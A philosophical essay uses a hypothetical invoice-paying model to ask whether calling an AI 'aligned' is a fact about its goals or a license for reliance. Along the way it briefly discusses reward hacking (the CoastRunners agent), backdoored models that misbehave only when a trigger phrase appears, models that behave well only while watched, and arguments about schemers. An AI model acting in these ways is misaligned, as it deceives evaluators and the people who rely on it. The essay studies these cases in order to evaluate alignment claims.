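# Reading "aligned" as a license to predict and rely on a model

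## Two ways to read the claim that a model is aligned

People call an artificial intelligence (AI) system aligned when it acts in accordance with human intentions or values. They use the word both for the research problem of building such systems and as a verdict on particular ones. A developer tests a model and reports that it is aligned, and customers use that report to decide how much to leave to the model. The verdict can be a factual claim about which goals the model has internally, or it can be a license to predict the model as if it had certain goals and to rely on it to a stated degree. Older philosophical work on minds, truth and evidence bears on both readings.

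Suppose a firm receives about 400 supplier invoices a week, and two clerks check each one before the firm pays it. A vendor offers a language model with access to the firm's order book, payment ledger and bank account, and describes the model as aligned in its documents. The firm has tried the model on 2,000 old invoices, and it paid or held every one correctly. The finance director must now decide whether to let it pay invoices unattended.

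Developers train such a model instead of writing out its decision rules. They start with a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and run a procedure that changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs score well on a body of examples or earn a high reward. The finished network is the trained model. An evaluation runs the trained model on chosen cases and scores its outputs, as the firm did with its old invoices. Deployment begins when the outputs take effect, here when the model's payment order moves money. Conditions may differ between evaluation and deployment. There may be new suppliers, a new invoice format, fraudsters who adapt, or no clerks in the room. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift, or shift for short. A shift can matter even when the task stays the same. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean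 Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) reports that models that added numbers almost perfectly at the lengths covered in training collapsed on longer ones, although the rule for addition does not change with length.

Calling a model aligned also requires saying what it is aligned with. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates alignment with instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, and a system can satisfy one of these and fail another. He cites an agent that researchers trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent went round in circles, scored highly and never finished the race. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) even objects that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning. For the payments model, the relevant intention is fairly easy to specify, since the firm wants money to leave the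 bank only when the firm owes it. But specifying that intention doesn't settle what kind of claim the vendor has made.

### The inner-fact reading and the license reading

On the inner-fact reading, "aligned" describes a determinate fact about the goals or values inside the model. The idea comes from the way people explain one another. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats having a goal, such as running the Boston marathon, as having a mental state that directs behavior towards whatever is likely to achieve the goal and away from whatever is not. On this reading, the vendor's claim is true if something inside the model steers it towards paying what the firm owes and nothing else. If the model has a different goal, the claim is false even if the model never made a wrong payment, since a different goal may call for the same payments. Warrant is the support that evidence gives to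 a claim or to an act of reliance. The vendor's claim lacks warrant if the evidence does not favor this goal over its rivals, though the claim might still be true by luck.

On the license reading, "aligned" entitles people to predict the model in a certain way and to rely on it accordingly. Reliance means acting on the assumption that the model will behave as predicted, so that something is lost if it does not. A director who sends the clerks home relies on the model; one who keeps them checking every payment hardly does. A license also has a scope, the model version, tasks and conditions that it covers. The vendor's might read: this version, invoices under $10,000 from existing suppliers, no more than one wrong payment in 1,000. Such a license holds good if the model behaves that way within the scope, whatever goes on inside it, and fails if one payment in fifty goes wrong. It is unwarranted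 if nobody has gathered evidence that supports relying on the model to that degree. Years of correct payments afterwards would not change the fact that the director had no good reason to sign on the first day. (Whether a license that holds good is thereby *true* depends on one's account of truth, and pragmatists, who tie truth to inquiry and practice, have their own answer.)

The license reading draws heavily on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, apply this stance to language models, holding that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behavior by modeling it as an agent with that belief. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and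 the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, comes close to the license reading, but his reasons have more to do with governance than with doubts about inner goals. He wants institutions to keep asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost.

### Plus, quus and the payments record

The inner-fact reading is the natural one, and a director who could inspect the model and see its goal would have little need for another. Some writers look for an alternative because a finite amount of behavior is consistent with many different goals. The best-known argument of this type is in Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, which uses arithmetic as its example.

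Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A skeptic objects that by "plus" she has always meant another function, quus, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives in Kripke's form:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus both give 22 for 12 and 10, and 112 for 56 and 56. Even if she had worked through all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, the two functions would agree on every one. They differ at 68 and 57, where plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Her past answers therefore cannot show which function she was computing. Replacing the 5 with a 6, or raising the threshold to 60, produces another function that fits her record just as well. The skeptic admits that the suggestion that she was computing quus is wild, and asks only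 for the fact about her that makes it false.

A trained network's record can fit two goals in the same way. Suppose that among the firm's 2,000 old invoices, every invoice that matched a purchase order was one that the firm owed, and every invoice that did not match was one that it did not owe. Then two goals call for exactly the same 2,000 decisions:

| Invoice | Goal: pay what the firm owes | Goal: pay what matches an order |
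|---|---|---|
| Matches an order, goods delivered | pay | pay |
| No order on file | hold | hold |
| Amount higher than on the order | hold | hold |
| Second copy of an invoice already paid | hold | pay |

The old invoices happened to include no second copies, so the last row is the firm's 68 + 57.

This rival is much less strange than quus. Checking that an invoice matches an order is easier than working out what the firm owes, and training on invoices like these would reward both equally. The same thing happened in practice with the CoastRunners agent, which learned to get a high score instead of finishing the race. A rival closer to Kripke's would be "pay what the firm owes as long as clerks are checking", and some models do follow rules of this kind. Smith and colleagues discuss models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger phrase appears, so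 an evaluation that leaves out the phrase won't detect the misbehavior.

### Not knowing the goal, and there being no goal to know

So far the table supports only the modest conclusion that the director does not know which goal the model has. Kripke's skeptic draws a much stronger conclusion, and writers on AI often treat the two as the same.

Underdetermination, the more modest problem, means that the evidence fits more than one goal, though the model may well have exactly one. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) treats a person's values as psychological facts but holds that many sets of values are consistent with any given behavior, so an AI watching the person may infer the wrong ones. In *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024), a visitor who keeps silent in a cemetery may be following a rule of reverence or may just have a sore throat, and a doctor could determine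 which. In general, underdetermination shrinks as evidence grows. If the firm adds fifty duplicates to its test, a model with the order-matching goal should pay all fifty, and a model with the debt goal should pay none.

Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that nothing about the model, known or unknown, determines which of the goals it has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the skeptic's worry is about indeterminacy. He grants the woman a perfect memory, lets her cite any fact about her mind or behavior, and argues that none of these facts determines that she meant plus. More invoices would not answer this argument. If it also holds for models, then on the inner-fact reading there is no fact for the vendor's claim to describe, and no evidence could warrant that claim.

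In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that a measure of goal-directedness captures only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. It did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, since many different settings of the weights can realize the same goal. But the result is stronger evidence that goals are hard to detect in the weights than that they don't exist. Each network had learned one of the two tasks, and testing it on a few examples of each would presumably have shown which. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifier's limits may explain its failure, though they suspect a deeper cause.

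They also say that the prevailing view is the opposite one, that a system's internals can encode identifiable goals. So the premise of indeterminacy is contested, and its opponents have at least two replies.

One reply is that plus is simpler than quus, so anyone who has to choose between them should choose plus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists simplicity among the answers that Kripke considers and rejects. Simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses once it is settled that one of them is right, but the skeptic is asking what would make one right. The appeal to simplicity works better against underdetermination, if training does favor simple functions. Even there, how much it helps is uncertain. Barman and colleagues examined six ways of biasing models towards the correct rule for addition; many of these raised accuracy on longer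 numbers, but none removed the collapse. In the payments case, simplicity may even favor the wrong goal, because order matching is the simpler of the two.

The other reply, from causal structure, is the better one for machines. We can inspect a network and experiment on it in ways we can't with a person's past. Its weights determine how it will treat a second copy before anyone submits one, apart from any randomness that developers add. The matching answer for people is that a person's dispositions determine what she means. Kripke rejects it partly because nobody has a disposition to add numbers too long to add in a lifetime. That objection is much weaker against a model that accepts inputs only up to a fixed length.

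His objection from error still applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who always forgets to carry when adding, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means by "+", 28 is the right answer for her function, so it isn't a mistake. Likewise, a model that pays a second copy may be pursuing the debt goal badly or the order-matching goal well, and we can't tell which from the output alone. Causal evidence can help. The payment is better described as a mistake if the model consults the ledger, registers that no debt remains and goes wrong only at the last step. If the ledger makes no difference to what the model does, it is better described as pursuing the order-matching goal.

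When two goals are as far apart as these, there is probably a fact about which one the model has. There may be no such fact when the goals are closer. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who believes he left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether a model aims to pay what the firm owes or what a careful clerk would pay. The director can accept that until the two aims call for different payments.

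In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan claims to have proved that nobody can know whether a language model has learned a misaligned version of its goals until it misbehaves. But a test with second copies can expose the order-matching goal before any money is lost. Arvan is right that testing never rules out every rival goal, but his standard for knowledge is too strict. If the mere possibility of another rival ruled out knowledge, nobody would know how any untested thing will behave.

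The license reading does not need a fact about the model's goal, so indeterminacy does not undermine it. Underdetermination is still a problem, because the 2,000 old invoices equally support predicting the model as if it wanted to pay debts and predicting it as if it wanted to match orders, and these licenses give opposite predictions for a second copy of an invoice. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives formal bounds on what past behavior can reveal about an AI system's beliefs. The director wants to know whether a good record on past invoices gives her any warrant for relying on the model with a kind of invoice that nobody has tried, when the money may not come back.

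## How the intentional stance assigns goals to a machine

To predict the payments model as if it had goals, the finance director has to choose the goals and then work out what the model would do if it had them. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) illustrates how people do this with the example of a chess player trying to predict a computer opponent's next move.

The player could adopt the physical stance and use the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to trace each input through the circuits to a move. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables. She could instead adopt the design stance, ignoring the circuits and assuming that the machine works as its makers intended. If she has the program, she can follow its instructions by hand to find the move. Or she could adopt the intentional stance and ask which move would be best for a player who wants to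 win, knows the rules and can see the board. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent did best to treat them as rational players.

The easier methods rest on more assumptions. A design-stance prediction fails if something breaks. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) notes that anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the dial, but if someone pumps it full of liquid helium, predicting what it will do requires physics. An intentional prediction can also fail when everything is in working order, because the program may be too weak to find the best move. The same person can play against a machine from the intentional stance, improve it from the design stance and repair it from the physical stance.

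The director is left with the intentional stance for the payments model, because the physical stance is hopeless and the design stance gives only partial help. The vendor knows what the training rewarded, so it can make rough predictions, such as that the model will do poorly on invoices in a language the training left out. The weights amount to a complete program, but following them by hand would take billions of multiplications per invoice, and the director would learn nothing she couldn't learn by running the model.

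### Choosing the beliefs and desires

In Dennett's procedure, someone predicting a system's behavior first decides to treat it as a rational agent. Next, they work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. Finally, they predict that it will do what would further those desires if those beliefs were true.

The main rule for beliefs is to ascribe to the system every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. Someone in a lecture room could easily find out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but she forms no belief about it because she has no interest in it. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a lie or a trick of the light. For people, the predictor starts with desires for survival, food, comfort and the like, then adds desires for whatever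 they believe will get them these things. The predictor also assumes that the system is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate when it falls short.

Suppose an existing supplier sends an invoice for $4,000. The order book shows a matching order, and the ledger shows that the firm paid this same invoice last week. The model can read both, so the director attributes to it the belief that the firm ordered the goods and has already paid for them. If she also attributes to it a desire to pay what the firm owes, she predicts that it will hold the invoice. If she instead attributes to it a desire to pay any invoice that matches an order, she predicts that it will pay, even though its beliefs are the same.

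So the prediction depends on the choice of desire, and the rule "ascribe the desires it ought to have" is less helpful with a trained model than with a person. When Dennett imagines predicting unfamiliar creatures on another planet, he relies on natural selection having shaped them to pursue roughly what they need. Training shapes a language model in a similar way, but it favors only what earned reward on the training examples. The payments model's purpose suggests the debt goal, but the behavior rewarded in training fits the order-matching goal just as well. If the director goes by purpose, she assumes the model has the goal its makers hoped for, when she wanted to find out whether it does.

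Failed predictions should correct the director, but they may do so slowly. Dennett observes that when someone behaves unexpectedly, we first suppose that he lacked information or weighed his goals differently, and only later doubt his rationality. If the model pays a second copy of an invoice, the director can say that it wanted to pay debts and overlooked the ledger entry. Behavior is evidence about a desire only if we assume something about beliefs, and evidence about a belief only if we assume something about desires. A man standing under a tree shows that he thinks it is raining only if he wants to stay dry. To test an explanation, the director can hold one of the two fixed. If she puts the ledger entry directly into the model's instructions and the model still pays, missing information becomes a much less plausible excuse.

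### Lecterns and thermostats

If accurate prediction were enough to give something goals, anything could have them. Dennett raises this problem with the lectern in his lecture room, which could be said to believe it is at the center of the civilized world and to want above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

He answers that attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that it would stay where it was, and he chose its belief and desire to fit that. The same test applies to goals that a vendor infers from a finished record. They have to help the director predict decisions that would have been harder to foresee without them. How much they help with actual language models is an empirical question.

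The thermostat is a harder case because people who don't know how it works get useful predictions by supposing that it wants the room at a certain temperature. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, in a thin sense. The same device would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other sensors, so little about the device itself makes its states concern heat. He then imagines giving it an eye that recognizes shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. As these connections multiply, the device could do fewer other jobs without internal changes, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its beliefs are about this room and its temperature. He finds no sharp point at which real belief begins.

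A model that reads only invoices and orders could be described equally well as having a goal about debts or as matching library loans to requests. If its decisions also vary in the right way with the ledger, delivery notes and supplier emails, the goal about debts becomes a much more specific and better supported description.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds the condition that a goal should unite behaviors that no single mechanism explains. Its example is an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers just those behaviors, but saying that the animal wants food brings them together. A simple thermostat fails this condition because the same mechanism closes its switch every time. For the payments model, the condition favors goals that cover several kinds of decision, such as holding a duplicate, querying a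 changed bank account and releasing a payment once a missing delivery arrives.

### Patterns, compression and noise

The predictive gain from the intentional stance seems to depend on who is predicting, but Dennett argues that the regularities it picks out exist whether or not anyone uses them. He is answering the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians able to predict every particle on Wall Street. These Martians would not need the intentional stance, which may suggest that people have beliefs only from the point of view of less capable observers. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a regularity. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict the exact movements of his fingers on the phone, but they may not notice that countless other movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market.

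Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses data compression to explain what such a regularity is. He prints six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. All six start from the same pattern, in which every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones to form five black bars. He then adds random noise, in different amounts for most of the frames. Listing a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than that list, even if the description has to mention exceptions.

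The saving can be estimated. If a fraction *p* of the dots depart from the bars, the most economical code for marking the exceptions needs about 900 × *H*(*p*) bits, where

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

For the six frames, this gives:

| Frame | Dots that depart from the bars | Bits to mark the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 |
| B | 10% | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 730 |
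| E | 33% | 823 |
| F | 50% | 900 |

Describing the bars themselves takes a few more bits, so frame F has no bar pattern left, although the same program produced it. In frame E, the pattern is still real even though a third of the dots are wrong.

Such a pattern still exists when someone knows everything about the level below. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Someone could in principle arrange around ten trillion cells into a computer that plays chess against itself. Applying the rule would predict every cell perfectly, but it would take an enormous calculation. An observer who realizes that the cells are playing chess can usually guess what happens next by looking for a good move, though the guess may be wrong when the program plays badly. Similarly, people who hold a model's weights have the complete low-level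 description, but they may still find a description in terms of goals useful.

In the payments case, listing the model's decisions on the old invoices one by one takes 2,000 bits. Anyone who can work out what the firm owes can replace the whole list with "it pays what the firm owes." "It pays what matches an order" replaces the list equally well, so both patterns are real.

If the model also receives fifty second copies and pays them all, the order-matching description still has no exceptions. The debt description has fifty exceptions in 2,050 decisions. Marking them takes about 340 bits, so the description is still far shorter than a list of all the decisions and still counts as a real pattern. But those fifty exceptions cost the firm money. The length of a description depends on how many exceptions it has and not on how serious they are, so a goal can be a real pattern in a model's behavior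 and still be a poor guide to what the model will do when it matters.

### Two interpreters who both make money

Dennett has two people, Jones and Brown, bet on the next dot in a series. Jones sees only the bars and allows for a high rate of error. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he needs to allow for only about 5 percent error, but his predictions take much longer to calculate. Brown says that his pattern is more real than Jones's, and Jones replies that he is making money.

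Suppose each bet wins or loses a dollar and Jones is wrong a third of the time, as in frame E. He gains about 34 cents per bet on average, and Brown gains 90 cents. If Jones can place three bets while Brown is working out one, Jones makes more. For Dennett, the choice between them depends on practical matters such as effort and how dangerous the errors are.

In a second example, Jones and Brown interpret a woman named Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires mostly agree, but they sometimes predict different actions. Brown may predict that she will kill herself while Jones predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Dennett doesn't think this shows that Brown understood her better. Jones can count the case as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order steak or lobster. If each is right in some of their disagreements, with no pattern to who is right when,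 both accounts may go on predicting well, and no further fact about Ella makes one of them correct.

This indeterminacy is more radical than the kind described by the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Switching between those scales doesn't change a prediction about whether water will freeze, whereas Jones and Brown make different predictions, sometimes about whether someone will die.

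A test with second copies of invoices would favor the same one of the payments model's two goals every time, so its case differs from Ella's. The cases would be alike only if the model paid some second copies and held others, and nothing about the invoices distinguished the two groups. There might then be no fact about which goal the model had, but the director would still know enough not to let it pay second copies unattended.

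The example also shows a limit to the comparison with betting. Jones gets rich on a noisy pattern without knowing in advance which bets will lose, because every mistake costs him the same small amount. The director needs to know where the errors will occur, since a few of them could cost more than all the correct payments save.

### Why Dennett is neither a behaviorist nor an instrumentalist

According to lecture notes by Protevi (2016), people usually call Dennett an instrumentalist, someone who thinks that talk of beliefs and desires is useful for prediction but describes nothing real. His 1971 paper can be read this way, because he writes there that his definition doesn't say that chess computers really have beliefs, and that the decision to treat them as if they did is pragmatic.

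Ten years later Dennett rejects this reading of his work and admits encouraging it. He says we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but the facts about how well it would work if we did are "perfectly objective". He also claims that any system is a believer in the full sense if we can use the stance to predict its behavior reliably and in great variety. In 1991 he calls his position a mild realism, but leaves the choice of label to anyone who finds labels helpful.

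Dennett isn't a behaviorist either. The psychologist B. F. Skinner looked for laws that connect physical stimuli to bodily movements without mentioning beliefs or desires. Dennett considers a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose for food. If the bar is moved an inch further away, such a law predicts that the mouse will take four steps and poke the air. Anyone who thinks the mouse wants the food will expect a fifth step. A behaviorist might reply that the mouse has learned to bring about an effect, the bar going down. But by that reasoning, a man who has learned to choose the longer of two pictures should choose the one that *is* longer, even when an optical illusion makes it look shorter. He will actually choose the one that looks longer to him, so we need his beliefs to predict his choice.

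On this view, goals can also be causes. Dennett compares a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window in New York with the same sign in Tokyo. The New York sign draws a bigger crowd because more people there understand it, and changing its typeface would make much less difference than changing its meaning. He concludes that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has found a real causal power.

This means that a description of the model's goals can be wrong, no matter how useful the director found it. She can also use the intentional stance without accepting everything Dennett says about belief, because the license reading doesn't depend on whether a predictable system really has goals.

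### What philosophers say about language models

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behavior well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) judge such explanations by whether their predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and are easy to derive. "The apple fell because it wanted to" is easy to derive, but no one can use it to predict when an apple will want to fall.

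One example for language models is a prompt that introduces Lu as a professor of French history. The model then writes that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation based on training data and weights would be correct but almost impossible to use. We can predict most of the same output by saying that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. Ascribing beliefs can still be useful when the model makes some errors. If it wrongly says that Lu teaches at Harvard, ascribing that belief to it still predicts that it will give Lu an office in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu constantly contradicted one another, ascribing beliefs about Lu would be useless. If this happened with every subject, interpretationists would conclude that the model had no beliefs at all.

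Lederman and Mahowald also take GPT-4's ability to introduce names as some evidence that language models have attitudes, though they don't claim it settles the matter. They asked GPT-4 to make up a new name for a historical figure and describe him. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", whose life matches Robespierre's. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone, so anyone who denies that the model has intentions needs another account of how the name refers to Robespierre.

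David Chalmers takes a more cautious position, quasi-interpretivism, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behavior as that of something with the belief, and quasi-desires work the same way. This leaves open whether a quasi-belief is also a genuine belief. The position suits the license reading well because the director can talk about what the model quasi-wants without settling whether it has genuine desires. But it has the same difficulty with rival goals, since a record of behavior that fits two different desires also fits both of the corresponding quasi-desires.

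Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein apply a stricter test in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), looking for both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They argue that language models do have internal representations, partly based on research into their inner workings, but they find the evidence on dispositions inconclusive. A model would need both to have goals. It could, for example, represent debts accurately and still have no settled tendency to pay them.

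Belrose and Pope take the opposite view, which they call goal reductionism, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They dispute the researcher Joe Carlsmith's argument that training may well produce schemers, models that behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. They think people take this argument seriously because they picture a goal as a separate component that explains a model's behavior. In their view, a model learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and people use the word "goal" to sum up some of the resulting patterns.

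Belrose and Pope give the example of a hospital planning system that generates many plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and chooses the one with the lowest score. They expect that if it generates enough plans, it will pick something absurd, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. So even a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue that objective in any sensible way.

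The example is a good argument against the idea that an "objective" inside a machine must work like a human desire. But it also supports a reply to reductionism. Belrose and Pope can predict the endless cleaning only because they know how the system works inside. They would not have predicted it from a record of ordinary operations.

A second reply is that goals can cause behavior without being separate components. Belrose and Pope count Dennett among the reductionists, but he thinks the patterns we call beliefs and desires cause behavior, as the restaurant sign illustrates.

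The reductionist answer to Jerry Fodor's puzzle about frogs has a similar weakness. Fodor, a philosopher, asked how evolution could select frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots, when almost every black dot in their environment is a fly. Belrose and Pope reply that evolution only has to produce frogs that behave correctly in the situations they are likely to meet. That is true, but the finance director is worried about unlikely ones. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that nobody yet knows which patterns of behavior will dominate when conditions differ from training.

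### Does successful prediction need an inner explanation?

The main objection to all such views is that a system can behave correctly for the wrong reasons. Ned Block gave the best-known example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His imaginary machine stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whenever someone types a sentence, it finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass any conversation test that fits within the limit, although it only looks up replies. Block concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behavior as well as on the behavior itself.

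One reply is that nobody could build such a lookup table. Even for invoices, ten features with twenty possible values each would require 20¹⁰ entries, or about ten trillion, and conversations are far more varied. A system of realistic size has to exploit some structure in its task. Belrose and Pope cite a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs. It did well on sums outside the training set, so it can't have been retrieving stored answers to those. Making this reply means conceding that behavior tells us something about a system's internals. Dennett accepts this, saying that his criterion puts a severe constraint on what a genuine believer can be like internally.

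Another reply is that, by the interpretationist's own standards, treating a system as a lookup table sometimes explains its behavior better than treating it as a believer. Lederman and Mahowald say this about ELIZA, an early chatbot, because treating it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes and treating it as a believer doesn't. This is convincing for ELIZA but doesn't work for Block's machine, which makes no such mistakes within its limit. Interpretationists must either accept that the machine has beliefs or add a condition about its internal workings, and intuitions about what seems intelligent are unlikely to settle which.

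The example matters less for reliance than for the theory of mind, because the director could safely rely on a complete table of correct decisions whether or not there was intelligence behind it. The danger is a table with gaps, such as a model that had memorized only the 2,000 old invoices. That model would also have a perfect record on those invoices, so the test needs invoices that the training did not include.

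Hilary Putnam's no-miracles argument in the philosophy of science is that the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Applied to goals, the argument is that thousands of correct predictions made by assigning a goal to a model would be a miracle if the model had no such goal inside it. Fodor held a view of this kind about people. He thought that the pattern in their behavior must come from a similar pattern of structures in the brain, partly hidden by noise.

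Dennett agrees that success sometimes needs this sort of explanation. A sailor does better off the coast of Maine with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart corresponds to the coast. But Dennett denies that a description of beliefs and desires has to correspond to similar structures in the head. To show how order can arise without such structures, he produces a second set of frames by scattering dots around five positions, with no edges anywhere. A simple procedure then picks small windows at random and turns all the dots in each one to the majority color, and black bars with fairly sharp edges emerge. A payments model might likewise pay almost exactly what the firm owes because hundreds of small heuristics together produce that result, even if nothing inside it represents a debt.

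*Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes a later passage of *True Believers* that separates the two claims. The passage treats it as established that there is a real pattern in behavior. It is a further hypothesis that a second pattern of roughly the same shape inside the brain produces the first, and one can doubt this without doubting that the behavioral pattern is real. Here the interpretationist seems right. Training selects models that do well on the training examples, so their success on similar cases is unsurprising whatever mechanism they use. Dennett had already said in 1971 that successful intentional predictions don't confirm any particular picture of a system's design. A vendor therefore can't use a good record alone as proof of an inner goal.

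But the reply leaves a problem for anyone who wants to predict further cases. Dennett notes that his two procedures put their edges in slightly different places. The first nearly always puts them at exactly the tenth dot, the twentieth and so on, while the second sometimes misses by one. He thinks it can be rational to ignore this and use the simpler description. That is sensible if a misplaced dot does no harm. When errors do serious harm, the process behind a pattern may matter because it affects where the pattern will break down, and evidence about the system's internals may then help with extrapolation.

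Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, criticizes a Microsoft study that credited GPT-4 with "sparks" of general intelligence after examining its outputs on many tasks. He argues that we can draw conclusions about a child or a crow from a behavioral test because biology gives us reason to think that their brains resemble ours in relevant ways. We have no such background knowledge about a language model, which was also trained on much of the internet. He recommends inner interpretability, the study of a network's weights and activations to find out what it represents and which algorithms it runs.

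His example of what can go wrong is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Hans was responding to unintentional cues from the people around him. The investigators discovered this by putting blinders on him, changing the questioner and using questioners who didn't know the answer. An interpretationist can point out that they never looked inside the horse, and that more varied behavioral tests were enough to show that "he is reading cues" predicted his taps better than "he is doing sums".

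That counters the claim that behavior can never tell real competence from imitation, but somebody had to think of trying a questioner who didn't know the answer. The director likewise has to think of trying second copies of invoices. If nobody thinks of the relevant test, the record may not include it, however long it is. Examining the model's internals might suggest what to try. Grzankowski's conclusion about intelligence may be too strong, but his practical advice is good.

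Philosophers still disagree about how strict the standard for a real pattern should be. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how much realism Dennett's account involves. It proposes judging a pattern by how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having it, and counts the pattern as well instantiated if a short program can produce that interpretation. By that standard, we would have weak grounds for attributing a goal to a model if the goal fit the model's behavior only through a long and contrived translation, even if the predictions were correct.

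They also disagree about how better interpretability would affect talk of goals. Lederman and Mahowald expect it to make little difference, since explanations based on a network's internals are about as hard to use as neuroscientific explanations of human behavior. This is a reasonable guess about a complete account of a large model, but it is less obviously right about a partial one. If researchers found a simple internal signal that showed when the payments model was about to ignore the ledger, that signal would predict the costly errors better than either goal does, and interpretationists would have no reason, on their own view, to prefer the goals.

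## How well talk of goals predicts what language models do

Interpretationists judge a goal description by how well it predicts, but almost any description predicts well compared with something bad enough. If the payments model holds very few invoices, "it pays nearly everything" will be right most of the time without mentioning debts or orders. So a forecaster has to compare the goal description with a rival. Predictive gain does this. It is the average logarithm of the probability that the goal description gives to what happened, divided by the probability that the rival gives to it. For *n* cases,

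gain = (1/*n*) Σ log₂ [*P*(what happened | goal description) / *P*(what happened | rival description)].

The result is in bits per case, the same unit as the savings on Dennett's dot patterns. A gain of half a bit per case means that the goal description shortens a record of 1,000 decisions by 500 bits more than the rival description does.

Suppose the finance director predicts 100 yes-or-no decisions from the goal of paying debts. She gives each prediction a probability of 95 percent, and 95 come true. Compared with a coin flip, she gains log₂(0.95/0.5), or 0.93 bits, on each success and loses 3.32 bits on each failure, for an average gain of 0.71 bits. Now the vendor writes a rule based only on what the training rewarded. The rule is right in 94 of the 100 cases and gives each prediction 94 percent. It gains about 0.67 bits per case over a coin flip, so the goal description improves on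 it by only about 0.04 bits.

The score depends on confidence as well as accuracy. If the director had given each prediction 99.9 percent, she would have scored 0.17 bits per case worse than the rule with the same 95 successes. The debt goal and the order-matching goal predict equally well on the firm's 2,000 old invoices, but their predictions differ sharply for a second copy of an invoice. If the chance of payment is 1 percent under the debt description and 99 percent under the order-matching description, one payment favors order matching by 6.6 bits.

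### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives an early formal version of this comparison. It covers any system that receives an input and returns an output at each step. A device description is a rule that maps inputs and past outputs directly to the next output. An agent description specifies a utility function, which scores outcomes, and predicts that the system will usually take one of the best actions by that score, with some rate of error.

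The observer doesn't know which rule or which goal is the right one, so the method averages over many of each, with a weight *w* for each candidate:

*M*(device) = Σ *w* × *P*(outputs | inputs, this rule)

*M*(agent) = Σ *w* × *P*(outputs | inputs, this goal)

If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(agent | record) = *M*(agent) / [*M*(agent) + *M*(device)].

The logarithm of *M*(agent)/*M*(device), divided by the number of steps, is the predictive gain of the agent description over the device description.

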